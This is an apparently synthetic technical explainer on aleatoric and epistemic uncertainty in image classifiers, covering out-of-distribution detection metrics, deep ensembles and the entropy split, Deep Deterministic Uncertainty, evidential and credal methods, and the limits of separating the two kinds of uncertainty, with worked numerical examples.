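# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in classifiers when unknown inputs share features with known classes

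## Two kinds of uncertainty and inputs from unknown classes

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled pictures, and in use it will eventually receive a picture of something that is not on the list. For example, a neural network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks cannot output "dog" when it is shown a dog, and it may well output "cat" with a probability close to 1. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on these three classes and found that dogs and cats largely overlapped in its internal representation.

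A classifier's uncertainty is called aleatoric when the input is ambiguous and epistemic when the network lacks the knowledge to deal with it. Uncertainty about a sharp photograph of a dog seems clearly epistemic, since any person can see that the animal is not a cat. However, the network picks its label from a much shorter numerical summary of the photograph, and in that summary a dog and a cat may be the same. It is disputed whether this still counts as missing knowledge or has become a kind of ambiguity.

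### From picture to probabilities

The network works in three steps. A chain of layers first turns the input *x*, a long list of pixel values, into a vector *z*, the activations of the last hidden layer. These are the features. Each known class *i* (a class the network learned to name) has its own vector of weights *w*ᵢ, and the product *w*ᵢ·*z* gives that class its score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, the probability of class *i* is

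exp(*w*ᵢ·*z*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*z*).

If the dog's features give "cat" a score of 6, "truck" 1 and "airplane" 0, the probabilities are about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The largest, 0.991, is the softmax confidence. Another common summary is the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has probability 1. In this example it is about 0.06, compared with 1.10 for an even split over the three classes (using natural logarithms).

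The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so none is left for "something else". The scores depend on the picture only through *z*, so two pictures with the same features get the same probabilities, however different they are otherwise.

### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that remains even if one knows the true label probabilities for the given input. Suppose a blurred handwritten digit lies between a 1 and a 7, and half the people who write such a shape mean a 1 and half a 7. Somebody who knew this would still be unable to name the digit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that more data would not help, because a larger collection would only contain more such shapes with conflicting labels. The labelling task can also create ambiguity when the image is clear. The textbook's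 example is a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug on it, where all three names are on the list of classes but the annotator may choose only one.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model or label rule is correct. For example, if a network has been trained only on digits, many different settings of its weights fit the training data equally well, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them to classify a picture of a shirt. Training on labelled pictures of shirts would remove this uncertainty, but it would also make shirts a known class.

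Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili will give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word but not about the toss. The two cases cannot be distinguished by these probabilities alone. Similarly, if a coin's bias is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the averaged probability of heads is ½, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

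The usual rule that more information can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty holds only for a fixed description of the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when described by one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, make the same point about predicting whether a house will sell within a month. Price and floor area leave a good deal of apparent randomness, much of which the location explains.

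### Unknown classes, near and far

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the training distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of input-label pairs where the training distribution has almost none. A new class therefore counts as OOD even if its pictures look exactly like those of a known class, because the training data never pair such pictures with the new label.

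*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) divides departures from the training distribution into shifts that preserve the labels and shifts that change them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system. When the system meets its first bicycle, it faces a new class, which is a semantic shift. At night it may see only familiar classes under changed conditions, which is a covariate shift. Noise and changes of style, such as from photograph to cartoon, are also covariate shifts. A detector of unknown classes should flag the bicycle, but a classifier that has learned dogs should recognise a blurry dog because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, it is still a dog. In most of this literature, an OOD input therefore means an input from an unknown class, one absent from the training labels.

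Unknown inputs that resemble the known classes are near-OOD, and those that clearly do not are far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD collections as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD collections as those that also differ in visual character. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to judge nearness by meaning, so they sorted the collections by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on that benchmark by definition.

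### Measuring detection

A detector gives every input an OOD score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the softmax confidence. Suppose we test it on 20 pictures from known classes and 5 from unknown ones. Of the pictures from known classes, 16 score 0.02, three score 0.20 and one, a cat in poor light, scores 0.45. Those from unknown classes score 0.60, 0.50, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.01. The last is our dog, with a confidence of 0.99.

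AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly drawn known input. With 5 unknown and 20 known pictures, there are 100 pairs to compare. The two highest-scoring unknown pictures each score higher than all 20 known ones, the next two each score higher than 16, and the dog scores higher than none. The unknown picture therefore has the higher score in 72 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

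FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Here 95% is 19 of the 20 known pictures, so the threshold must lie between 0.20 and 0.45, and the detector rejects only the badly lit cat. It accepts three of the five unknown pictures because they fall below the threshold, which gives an FPR@95 of 60%.

Benchmarks differ in which inputs they count as "positives", and this changes FPR@95. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses the known inputs, which gives the definition above. Version 1.5 uses the OOD inputs, so FPR@95 becomes the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In our example, the detector would have to catch all five unknown pictures, including the dog, which would mean rejecting all 20 known pictures. FPR@95 would then be 100% instead of 60% for the same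 scores. AUROC is the same under either choice.

Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence alone reaches an AUROC of between 75% and 99% on real benchmarks, depending on the data and the network, which is much better than its reputation suggests. Performance also depends heavily on how unfamiliar the unknown classes are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded subsets of a large ImageNet collection by how far their classes were from the known ones, and most methods gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. It is therefore better to treat near and far as ends of a scale than as two separate groups.

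### Why the source of the uncertainty matters for action

One can often decide whether to withhold an answer without knowing where the uncertainty comes from. Mucsányi and colleagues give a medical example in which calling a sick patient healthy carries a loss of 10, calling a healthy patient sick a loss of 1, and abstaining a loss of 0.5. If *q* is the probability of disease, the expected losses are 10*q*, 1 − *q* and 0.5, so abstaining has the lowest expected loss whenever *q* lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The calculation depends only on *q*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that is forced to decide. The source starts to matter when somebody can postpone the decision and do something in the meantime.

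Heiss and colleagues compare this to consulting several doctors. All of them may say that they cannot make a diagnosis, or each may give a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others. The average opinion could be the same in both cases, but a sensible patient would respond differently to each. It makes sense to repeat a blurred scan, but if the scan is clear and the doctors have never seen the disease, a second scan will not help and the patient needs a different doctor.

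| Situation | Kind of uncertainty | What can help | What will probably not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known object is blurred or partly hidden from view | Aleatoric | A new picture, perhaps from another angle; showing the user all plausible answers | More training pictures with the same defect |
| Several labels fit, and the task allows one | Aleatoric | Allowing several labels, or asking a narrower question | A larger network |
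| An object of an unfamiliar kind is in plain view | Epistemic | Handing the case to a human; later, labelling examples and retraining | Another picture of the same object |
| A known class appears in a form that is rare in the training data | Epistemic | Labelling more examples of that form | More examples of the common forms |

Most of the remedies in the table appear in Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook, in examples that run from product search to medical screening. Their match to the two kinds of uncertainty is partly inferred from the definitions, and it assumes that a system can tell the two kinds apart. With the dog, the scheme fails before that distinction matters, because a confidence of 0.99 triggers no action.

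### The expectation set out in 2017

If epistemic uncertainty reflects missing knowledge, it should be high on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and an estimate of it should be good for detecting them. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave this idea its standard form in deep learning. They claimed that epistemic uncertainty increases on examples from outside the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. If so, safety-critical systems need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

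They tested the claim on two tasks, estimating the depth of each pixel in a picture and assigning each pixel to a class. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they trained a network to predict the noise in its own outputs. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran every picture through the network 50 times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measured how much the outputs varied. They then compared test pictures from the training collection with pictures from an unrelated one. For the classification task, the training collection contained road scenes and the unrelated one contained building interiors.

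| Task | Test pictures | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Same collection | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Unrelated collection | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Classification | Same collection | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Classification | Unrelated collection | 0.264 | 11.8 |

(The depth figures are variances. In classification the aleatoric figure is an entropy, and the epistemic one is a variance of class scores in thousandths.)

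The depth results fit the claim well, but the classification results fit only half of it. In classification, the epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, as it should, but the aleatoric estimate, which Kendall and Gal describe as approximately constant, more than doubled. Chance variation between training runs seems an unlikely explanation, since the aleatoric estimate on familiar pictures stayed between 0.106 and 0.156 when the model was trained on a quarter or a half of the road scenes. Interiors may contain more ambiguous pixels than streets, or the estimate may respond to unfamiliarity when it should not. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

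Heiss and colleagues nevertheless repeat the expectation in 2026 for inputs far from the training data, while noting that the softmax outputs of modern networks tend to stay overconfident there. Mucsányi and colleagues write that new classes "naturally have high epistemic uncertainty", but not always, and that much depends on the assumptions built into the model. Kendall and Gal's own test also does not settle the harder case, where an unknown input resembles a known class, as a dog resembles a cat. The living rooms and road scenes in their test look very different from each other.

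## How a classifier's uncertainty is split into two parts

A single set of class probabilities cannot show whether the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric or epistemic, so separating the two requires more information. Most methods compare the predictions of several networks. Others make the network predict its own noise, measure how close an input's features are to those of the training data, or replace the single set of probabilities with a range of them.

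### Comparing the predictions of several networks

Suppose we train the same network ten times on the same pictures, each time from different random starting weights. The ten trained networks form a deep ensemble. They all fit the training data, so they make similar predictions on pictures like the ones they were trained on. Their predictions may differ on other pictures, although nothing in the training makes them differ.

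Dropout, which Kendall and Gal used in 2017, produces the members of an ensemble from one trained network. Each member is a run with a different random selection of units switched off. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used ensembles of 10 networks and 50 runs with dropout, which are typical numbers.

The theory behind both comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities using the training data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to settings that fit the labels well. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers treat the members as a small sample from it.

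Let *p*₁, …, *p*_M be the members' class probabilities for one input, *p̄* their average and *H* the entropy. The split is then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/M) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + [*H*(*p̄*) − (1/M) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ)].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and the bracket, the ensemble disagreement, is the epistemic part. Suppose that one member is correct but we do not know which. If we found out, the entropy of that member's prediction would remain, and the average over members is the amount we should expect to remain. The rest of the total comes from not knowing which member is correct. This epistemic part is never negative, because averaging the members' probabilities can raise the entropy above the members' average but never lower it below that average.

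Three cases, each with two members and two classes, show how this works. Entropies are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1.

| First member | Second member | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

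The value 0.08 is the entropy of a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01, calculated as −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01. In the first case, both members have learned that the input is ambiguous, as with a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7. In the second, each member is almost certain of a different class. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so only the individual predictions distinguish them.

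Ensemble disagreement is also known as mutual information, because it measures how much we would learn about which member is correct from seeing the true label. In the second case, the label would almost identify the correct member. In the first case, we would learn nothing from it, since both members gave it the same probability.

In the third case, the classifier confidently accepts an unknown input. If every member gives our dog a probability of 0.99 for "cat", the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, the same as for a clear photograph of a cat. The formula uses only the members' outputs, so it cannot be used to detect a mistake that all of them make. Members trained on the same pictures and the same list of classes may well make the same mistake.

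Many detectors use the total entropy as their OOD score instead of the disagreement. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains that if one kind of uncertainty is known to be low for an input, the total entropy is a good measure of the other. Standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so high total entropy there usually points to an unknown input. Where known inputs are often ambiguous, high total entropy can mean either an ambiguous input or an unknown one, as the first two rows of the table show.

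The split can also show which classes the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens (*Not Just How Much, But Where*, 2026) write the disagreement as a sum with one term per class, the members' average of *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*p̄*ₖ). In the second case above, each class contributes 0.46 of the 0.92 bits. With more classes the terms differ, which matters if some mistakes are worse than others. In grading eye scans for diabetic damage, disagreement between two harmless grades is less worrying than disagreement between a harmless grade and one that means the patient's sight is at risk. The exact term shrinks towards zero for classes with a very low average probability. Toure and Stephens therefore replace it with an approximation that stays sensitive to rare classes, the variance of *p*ₖ divided by twice its average.

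The main drawback of the method is the computing resources it needs. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training, storage and computation per picture as one network. Dropout avoids the extra training and storage but not the repeated runs. Kendall and Gal needed 150 milliseconds to process one picture on a graphics card, and 50 runs often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. If a network uses dropout only in its last few layers, only those layers need to be repeated, which takes much less computation.

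### Predicting a variance for the class scores

The aleatoric estimate in the 2017 experiment came from a network that predicted its own noise. The idea is easiest to follow when the output is a number, such as the distance to an object. The network has two outputs, a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², and training minimises

(*y* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*² + ½ log *σ*²,

where *y* is the true distance. Nobody has to tell the network how uncertain it should be. If its prediction is off by 2 metres, the squared error is 4. A predicted variance of 1 then gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict large variances for the kinds of input on which it tends to make large errors. In Kendall and Gal's depth pictures these were mainly distant objects, reflective surfaces and the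 edges where one object hides another.

The epistemic part comes from several members, again produced by an ensemble or dropout. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) gives a rule for any method that produces members. The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means. If three members predict means of 4, 5 and 6 with variances of 1, 2 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2 and the epistemic part is about 0.67. Their sum, about 2.67, is the variance of the combined prediction.

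A classifier has no numerical target, so Kendall and Gal applied the idea to the class scores. The network outputs a mean score and a variance for each class. It then draws random scores from normal distributions with these means and variances, puts each draw through the softmax function and averages the resulting probabilities. Training raises the average probability of the correct class. Kendall and Gal call this a peculiar model because an ordinary classifier can already express how uncertain the label is for each input. If a shape is a 1 half the time and a 7 otherwise, equal scores for the two classes are enough to predict this without a variance.

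After training, the calculation for a new input has four steps:

1. Run the input through every member to get a mean and a variance for each class score.
2. For each class, average the variances to get the aleatoric variance, and compute the variance of the means to get the epistemic variance.
3. Draw random scores around the average means twice, once with the aleatoric variance and once with the epistemic variance, and average the softmax probabilities of each set of draws.
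4. Compute the entropy of each of the two resulting sets of probabilities.

Some researchers stop after the second step and report the variances of the scores, as Kendall and Gal did for the epistemic half of their classification test.

The two entropies at the end do not add up to the total entropy, as Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori point out. Only the variances of the scores add up. The entropies also share a common part, because both sets of draws are centred on the same mean scores. If all members give the shape between a 1 and a 7 equal scores for the two classes, with no variance, they agree completely and the epistemic variance is zero. However, the softmax function turns equal scores into probabilities of one half, so the "epistemic" entropy is 1 bit, its maximum for two classes. The entropy split would correctly give this input zero epistemic uncertainty. The variances are therefore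 a safer estimate of epistemic uncertainty than these entropies.

The random draws add little computation because they repeat only the softmax step. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori compared small numbers of draws with 100,000 and found that at least 100 were necessary to keep sampling error from changing the predicted class. Predicting the variance also adds almost no computation. The epistemic part again takes most of the computation because it needs the members.

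### Measuring the density of the features

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, needs only one network and one run per picture. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the features and aleatoric uncertainty from the softmax output. An input whose features lie far from those of all training pictures gets a high epistemic estimate. If we add that input to the training set and refit the method, its features no longer lie in an empty region, so the estimate falls, as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires.

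The method first trains an ordinary classifier. It then runs the training pictures through the network once more and, for each class, computes the mean of the features and their covariance, which describes how far they spread in each direction. This places a bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate normal distribution) over each class. The density at a new input's features *z* is

*q*(*z*) = Σᵧ *q*(*y*) *q*(*z* | *y*),

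where *q*(*y*) is the share of class *y* in the training data and *q*(*z* | *y*) is the height of its cloud at *z*. The method requires no examples of unknown inputs.

To see what the density adds, suppose that a network distinguishes 1s from 7s by a single feature, *z*. The two digits are equally common, and *z* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for 1s and 6 for 7s. The best softmax classifier then gives "7" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(16 − 4*z*)). We reject inputs with a density below 0.013, which keeps 99% of the known digits.

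| Input | Feature | Probability of "7" | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 1 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | Accepted as a 1 |
| A shape between 1 and 7 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.054 | Known, but ambiguous |
| A jacket | 12 | above 0.9999 | 0.000000003 | Rejected |
| A pair of trousers | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | Accepted as a 1 |

The softmax output for the jacket is extremely confident because the class scores keep growing as the feature moves away from the boundary between the classes. But the density falls, so DDU rejects the jacket. The trousers, however, may get the same feature value as a 1 if the feature measures little more than how narrow the object is. Neither the density nor the softmax output would then distinguish the trousers from the digit.

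#### Keeping different inputs apart

Mukhoti and colleagues call this failure feature collapse. To make it less likely, they constrain the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. For any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, they want

*K*_L · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ *d*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) ≤ *K*_U · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂),

where *f* computes the features, each *d* is a distance, and *K*_L and *K*_U are positive constants. The lower bound, which they call sensitivity, prevents two different inputs from getting the same features. The upper bound, smoothness, prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which would make the classifier worse on new pictures of known classes.

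Two design choices encourage this behaviour. With residual connections, a block of layers takes an input *x* and outputs *x* + *g*(*x*), so information about the input can survive even if *g* discards it. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If *g* stretches no difference by more than a factor of 0.9, two inputs at distance 1 come out of the block between 0.1 and 1.9 apart, so they cannot coincide. If the factor is 1 or more, they could. In the experiment with handwritten digits described below, the limit for each layer was 3, so the constraint makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

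#### Trusting the entropy only where the density is high

DDU uses softmax entropy as its aleatoric estimate only for inputs with high density. For these inputs, low entropy means a clear example of a known class, and high entropy means an ambiguous one. If the density is low, DDU reports high epistemic uncertainty and ignores the entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues justify this partly by the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, which concerns the true label probabilities for an input, *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x*, *y*)/*p*(*x*). If an input never occurs in the distribution that produced the training data, this ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. There is no correct answer to whether a jacket is more likely to be the digit 1 or 7, so an entropy computed for the jacket does not estimate anything.

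If ensemble disagreement works as intended, one network's entropy must sometimes be misleading. Suppose two inputs have about the same total entropy, but the ensemble disagrees more about the first. The average entropy of the members is the total minus the disagreement, so it is lower for the first input, and at least one member must give that input the lower entropy. Anyone who had trained only that member would conclude that the first input was less uncertain. In the second row of the ensemble table, for example, both members have an entropy of only 0.08 bits, although the total is 1 bit.

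This variation also appears in practice. The 2021 version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports a test of 30 networks of the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, which are not among the ten classes, the distribution of softmax entropies varied considerably from one network to another. A single network may therefore give such pictures high entropy, but it cannot be relied on to do so.

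DDU takes class probabilities from the softmax layer and fits the clouds separately to estimate density. Computing the class probabilities from the clouds as well might seem simpler, but Mukhoti and colleagues advise against it because one set of clouds will not generally be best at both tasks. Good class probabilities require the model to predict the labels from the features as well as possible, while a good density requires it to describe where the features lie.

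#### The Dirty-MNIST experiment

To test whether the two measures capture different kinds of uncertainty, Mukhoti and colleagues needed ambiguous known inputs, but MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains very few. They used a generative network to blend pairs of digits into shapes that fit more than one label, then sampled several labels for each shape from other networks' predictions. The resulting dataset, Dirty-MNIST, contains equal numbers of these shapes and ordinary digits, with 120,000 pictures for training and 20,000 for testing. They used pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST as unknown inputs.

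They trained three networks on the digits and measured how well the softmax entropy and the feature density separated digits from clothes:

| Network | Residual connections and spectral normalisation | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | No | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | No | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 83.0% | 99.9% |

The entropy separated clear digits from blended ones about equally well in all three networks, but many clothes had the same entropy as the blended digits. The density in ResNet-18 separated almost all clothes from all digits, but did not distinguish clear digits from blended ones. The two measures therefore detected different kinds of uncertainty, as one would want from a split.

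In the two networks without the constraint, the densities of digits and clothes overlapped, but the three networks also differ in depth and general design, so the table does not isolate the effect of the constraint. A separate test trained a network on CIFAR-10 and took the unknown pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Removing spectral normalisation while keeping the residual connections lowered the AUROC of the density by only 0.4 points, so the residual connections may matter more than spectral normalisation.

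The test also favours the method in two ways. First, clothes look nothing like digits, so they are far-OOD inputs. Second, the procedure for making the blended digits discarded shapes on which an ensemble disagreed strongly, to remove meaningless scribbles. The remaining shapes are ambiguous in a way that networks can easily learn, which may not be true of ambiguous pictures in general.

A second experiment used the estimates for active learning, which means choosing which pictures to label. Active learning should favour inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, because the network learns little from labels for ambiguous inputs. The pool contained 60 blended digits for every ordinary one. Training began with 20 ordinary digits, and each round added labels for the five pictures with the highest uncertainty, up to a total of 300. With the feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy after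 240 labels. With the softmax entropy, it never exceeded about 50%, because that measure kept selecting blended digits. For an ensemble, disagreement also worked much better than total entropy. Splitting the uncertainty was therefore useful for a task other than detecting unknown classes.

DDU is about as fast as an ordinary classifier. In a task that assigns every pixel of a photograph to a class, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 264 milliseconds for one run of DDU and 275 for the ordinary network. An ensemble of three took 876 milliseconds, and five runs with dropout took 1,577. DDU does need storage for each class's covariance matrix, which has roughly as many entries as the square of the number of features. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, that is about 4 billion numbers.

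### Predicting a distribution over class probabilities

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) distinguishes methods that output one set of class probabilities, such as DDU, from methods that output a distribution over such sets. An ensemble belongs to the second group because its members are a sample from such a distribution. Prior networks and evidential networks try to produce the whole distribution in one run. *probly* (2026), a software package and survey of methods by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, describes the computation required by ensembles and repeated runs as the main motive for developing these single-run methods.

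The output is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number *α*ₖ for each class. If *α*₀ is the sum of these numbers, the expected probability of class *k* is *α*ₖ/*α*₀. A larger *α*₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around these expected probabilities. The numbers therefore act like counts of evidence. For example, ten heads in twenty tosses and a thousand heads in two thousand both suggest a fair coin, but the second result leaves much less doubt.

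The entropy split applies here too, with an average over the Dirichlet distribution in place of the average over members. For two classes, in bits:

| Dirichlet numbers | Expected probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| (99, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

The first row describes a well-understood ambiguous input. In the second, every pair of probabilities is equally plausible, as for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The split still assigns most of the uncertainty to the aleatoric part, because under most of these pairs the class is far from certain. Evidential methods therefore often use another measure, vacuity, which is the number of classes divided by *α*₀. Vacuity is 0.01 in the first row and 1 in the second. It is also low, at 0.02, in the third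 row, which corresponds to an input that the network accepts confidently.

Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks in 2018 together with a third category, distributional uncertainty. They write the prediction as an average over two unknowns, the weights *θ* and the class probabilities *π*:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∬ *p*(*y* | *π*) *p*(*π* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*π* d*θ*,

where *D* is the training data. The first factor contains the aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the class probabilities are known. The last contains the uncertainty about the weights. The middle factor describes how uncertain the class probabilities are for this input when the weights are fixed. This is the distributional uncertainty, and it should be high when the input does not come from the training distribution.

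The extra category matters because an ensemble can signal an unfamiliar input only through differences between its members. A prior network can do so with a single set of weights, by outputting a flat Dirichlet distribution. It must learn this response, so the original method trains it to output a concentrated distribution for known inputs and a flat one for examples of OOD inputs. Researchers usually leave out the average over weights, because it would require several networks again. They report the spread of the Dirichlet distribution as epistemic uncertainty, and so no longer separate the third category from the second.

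Evidential networks output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and set *α*ₖ to that evidence plus 1. With no evidence for any class, the distribution is flat. If a network with three classes outputs 27 units of evidence for "cat" and none for "airplane" or "truck", the *α* values are 28, 1 and 1. The expected probability of "cat" is then 0.93, and the vacuity is 3/30, or 0.1. Our dog would produce the same result if it had the same features as a cat, because these networks also compute the evidence from the features.

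Posterior networks, a related method, compute the evidence for each class from the density of the features, so an input far from all training data receives little evidence. DDU also uses feature density, but adds it after training instead of including it in the network during training. All these networks need only one run per picture, but they require a special output layer and training procedure. The faster computation may come with worse uncertainty estimates, since Hofman and colleagues found evidential and posterior networks among the weakest methods at detecting far-OOD inputs on ImageNet.

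### Using a set of probabilities

Credal methods output a set of plausible class probabilities without ranking them by likelihood. One such set contains every mixture of an ensemble's predictions. Hofman and colleagues also describe networks that output a lower and an upper limit for each class probability, and methods that collect the predictions of all models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one.

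One simple split uses the highest and lowest entropy of the predictions in the set. The highest is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the set contains every prediction between them, including (0.5, 0.5). The highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the same as in the entropy split.

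The two approaches give different results when most members agree. Suppose 99 of 100 members predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.01, 0.99). The entropy split gives an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.06 bits, because the one differing member hardly affects the average. The credal set is the same as before, so its epistemic uncertainty is still 0.92 bits. A credal method thus gives higher uncertainty when even one member responds differently to an unknown input, but one badly trained member can also distort its result more easily. Building the set from an ensemble takes as much computation as the ensemble itself. If all members give the same confident prediction, the set shrinks to a single point with no epistemic uncertainty.

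## Whether the two estimates measure different things

A method that splits uncertainty always outputs two estimates, even if both measure the same thing. Someone who sees a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one will take another picture instead of calling an expert, which is the wrong response if the picture shows an unknown class.

### The shared ceiling of the entropy split

The entropy split divides total entropy into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so an aleatoric estimate of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for the epistemic part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise this as one of several objections to the split.

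Suppose a badly blurred picture shows an object from an unknown class. Both kinds of uncertainty should be high, because the picture lacks detail and the network was not trained on such objects. But if the blur makes every member predict (0.5, 0.5), the epistemic part is zero, the same as for a blurred picture of a known object.

The ceiling rises with the number of classes and is 3.32 bits for ten classes. If five members each split their probability evenly between a separate pair of those classes, the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 2.32 bits. The ceiling therefore matters most when there are few classes, or when the members spread their probabilities over most of the classes.

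De Jong and colleagues produced the effect with artificial data. They placed points from two classes on a plane so that the classes were separate on the left and increasingly overlapped towards the right. They then trained a small network with dropout on these points. The epistemic estimate should rise beyond the training points on both sides, but it rose only on the left and stayed low on the right, where the aleatoric estimate was high.

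Wimmer and colleagues describe the problem for a learner that has seen no data. An ideal measure would put both its total and its epistemic uncertainty at the maximum, so subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would give an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin. They conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

The entropy split gives less than the maximum epistemic uncertainty to a learner that knows nothing about the outcome probabilities. For a coin whose bias is completely unknown, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits. If we learn that the coin has either two heads or two tails, it rises to the full 1 bit, although we now know more about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues therefore regard the epistemic part as a measure of conflict between hypotheses rather than of ignorance. It is high for an unknown input only if the ensemble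 members confidently predict different classes, so it is low when they are all unsure.

Disagreement also depends on where the predictions lie between 0 and 1. If two members assign probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 to a class, their disagreement is 0.007 bits. If they assign 0.85 and 0.95, the gap is the same but the disagreement is 0.021 bits, three times as much.

The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the members' predictions, so its accuracy depends on theirs. If the members are poorly trained and all predict (0.7, 0.3) for an unambiguous 1, the estimate is 0.88 bits, although the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

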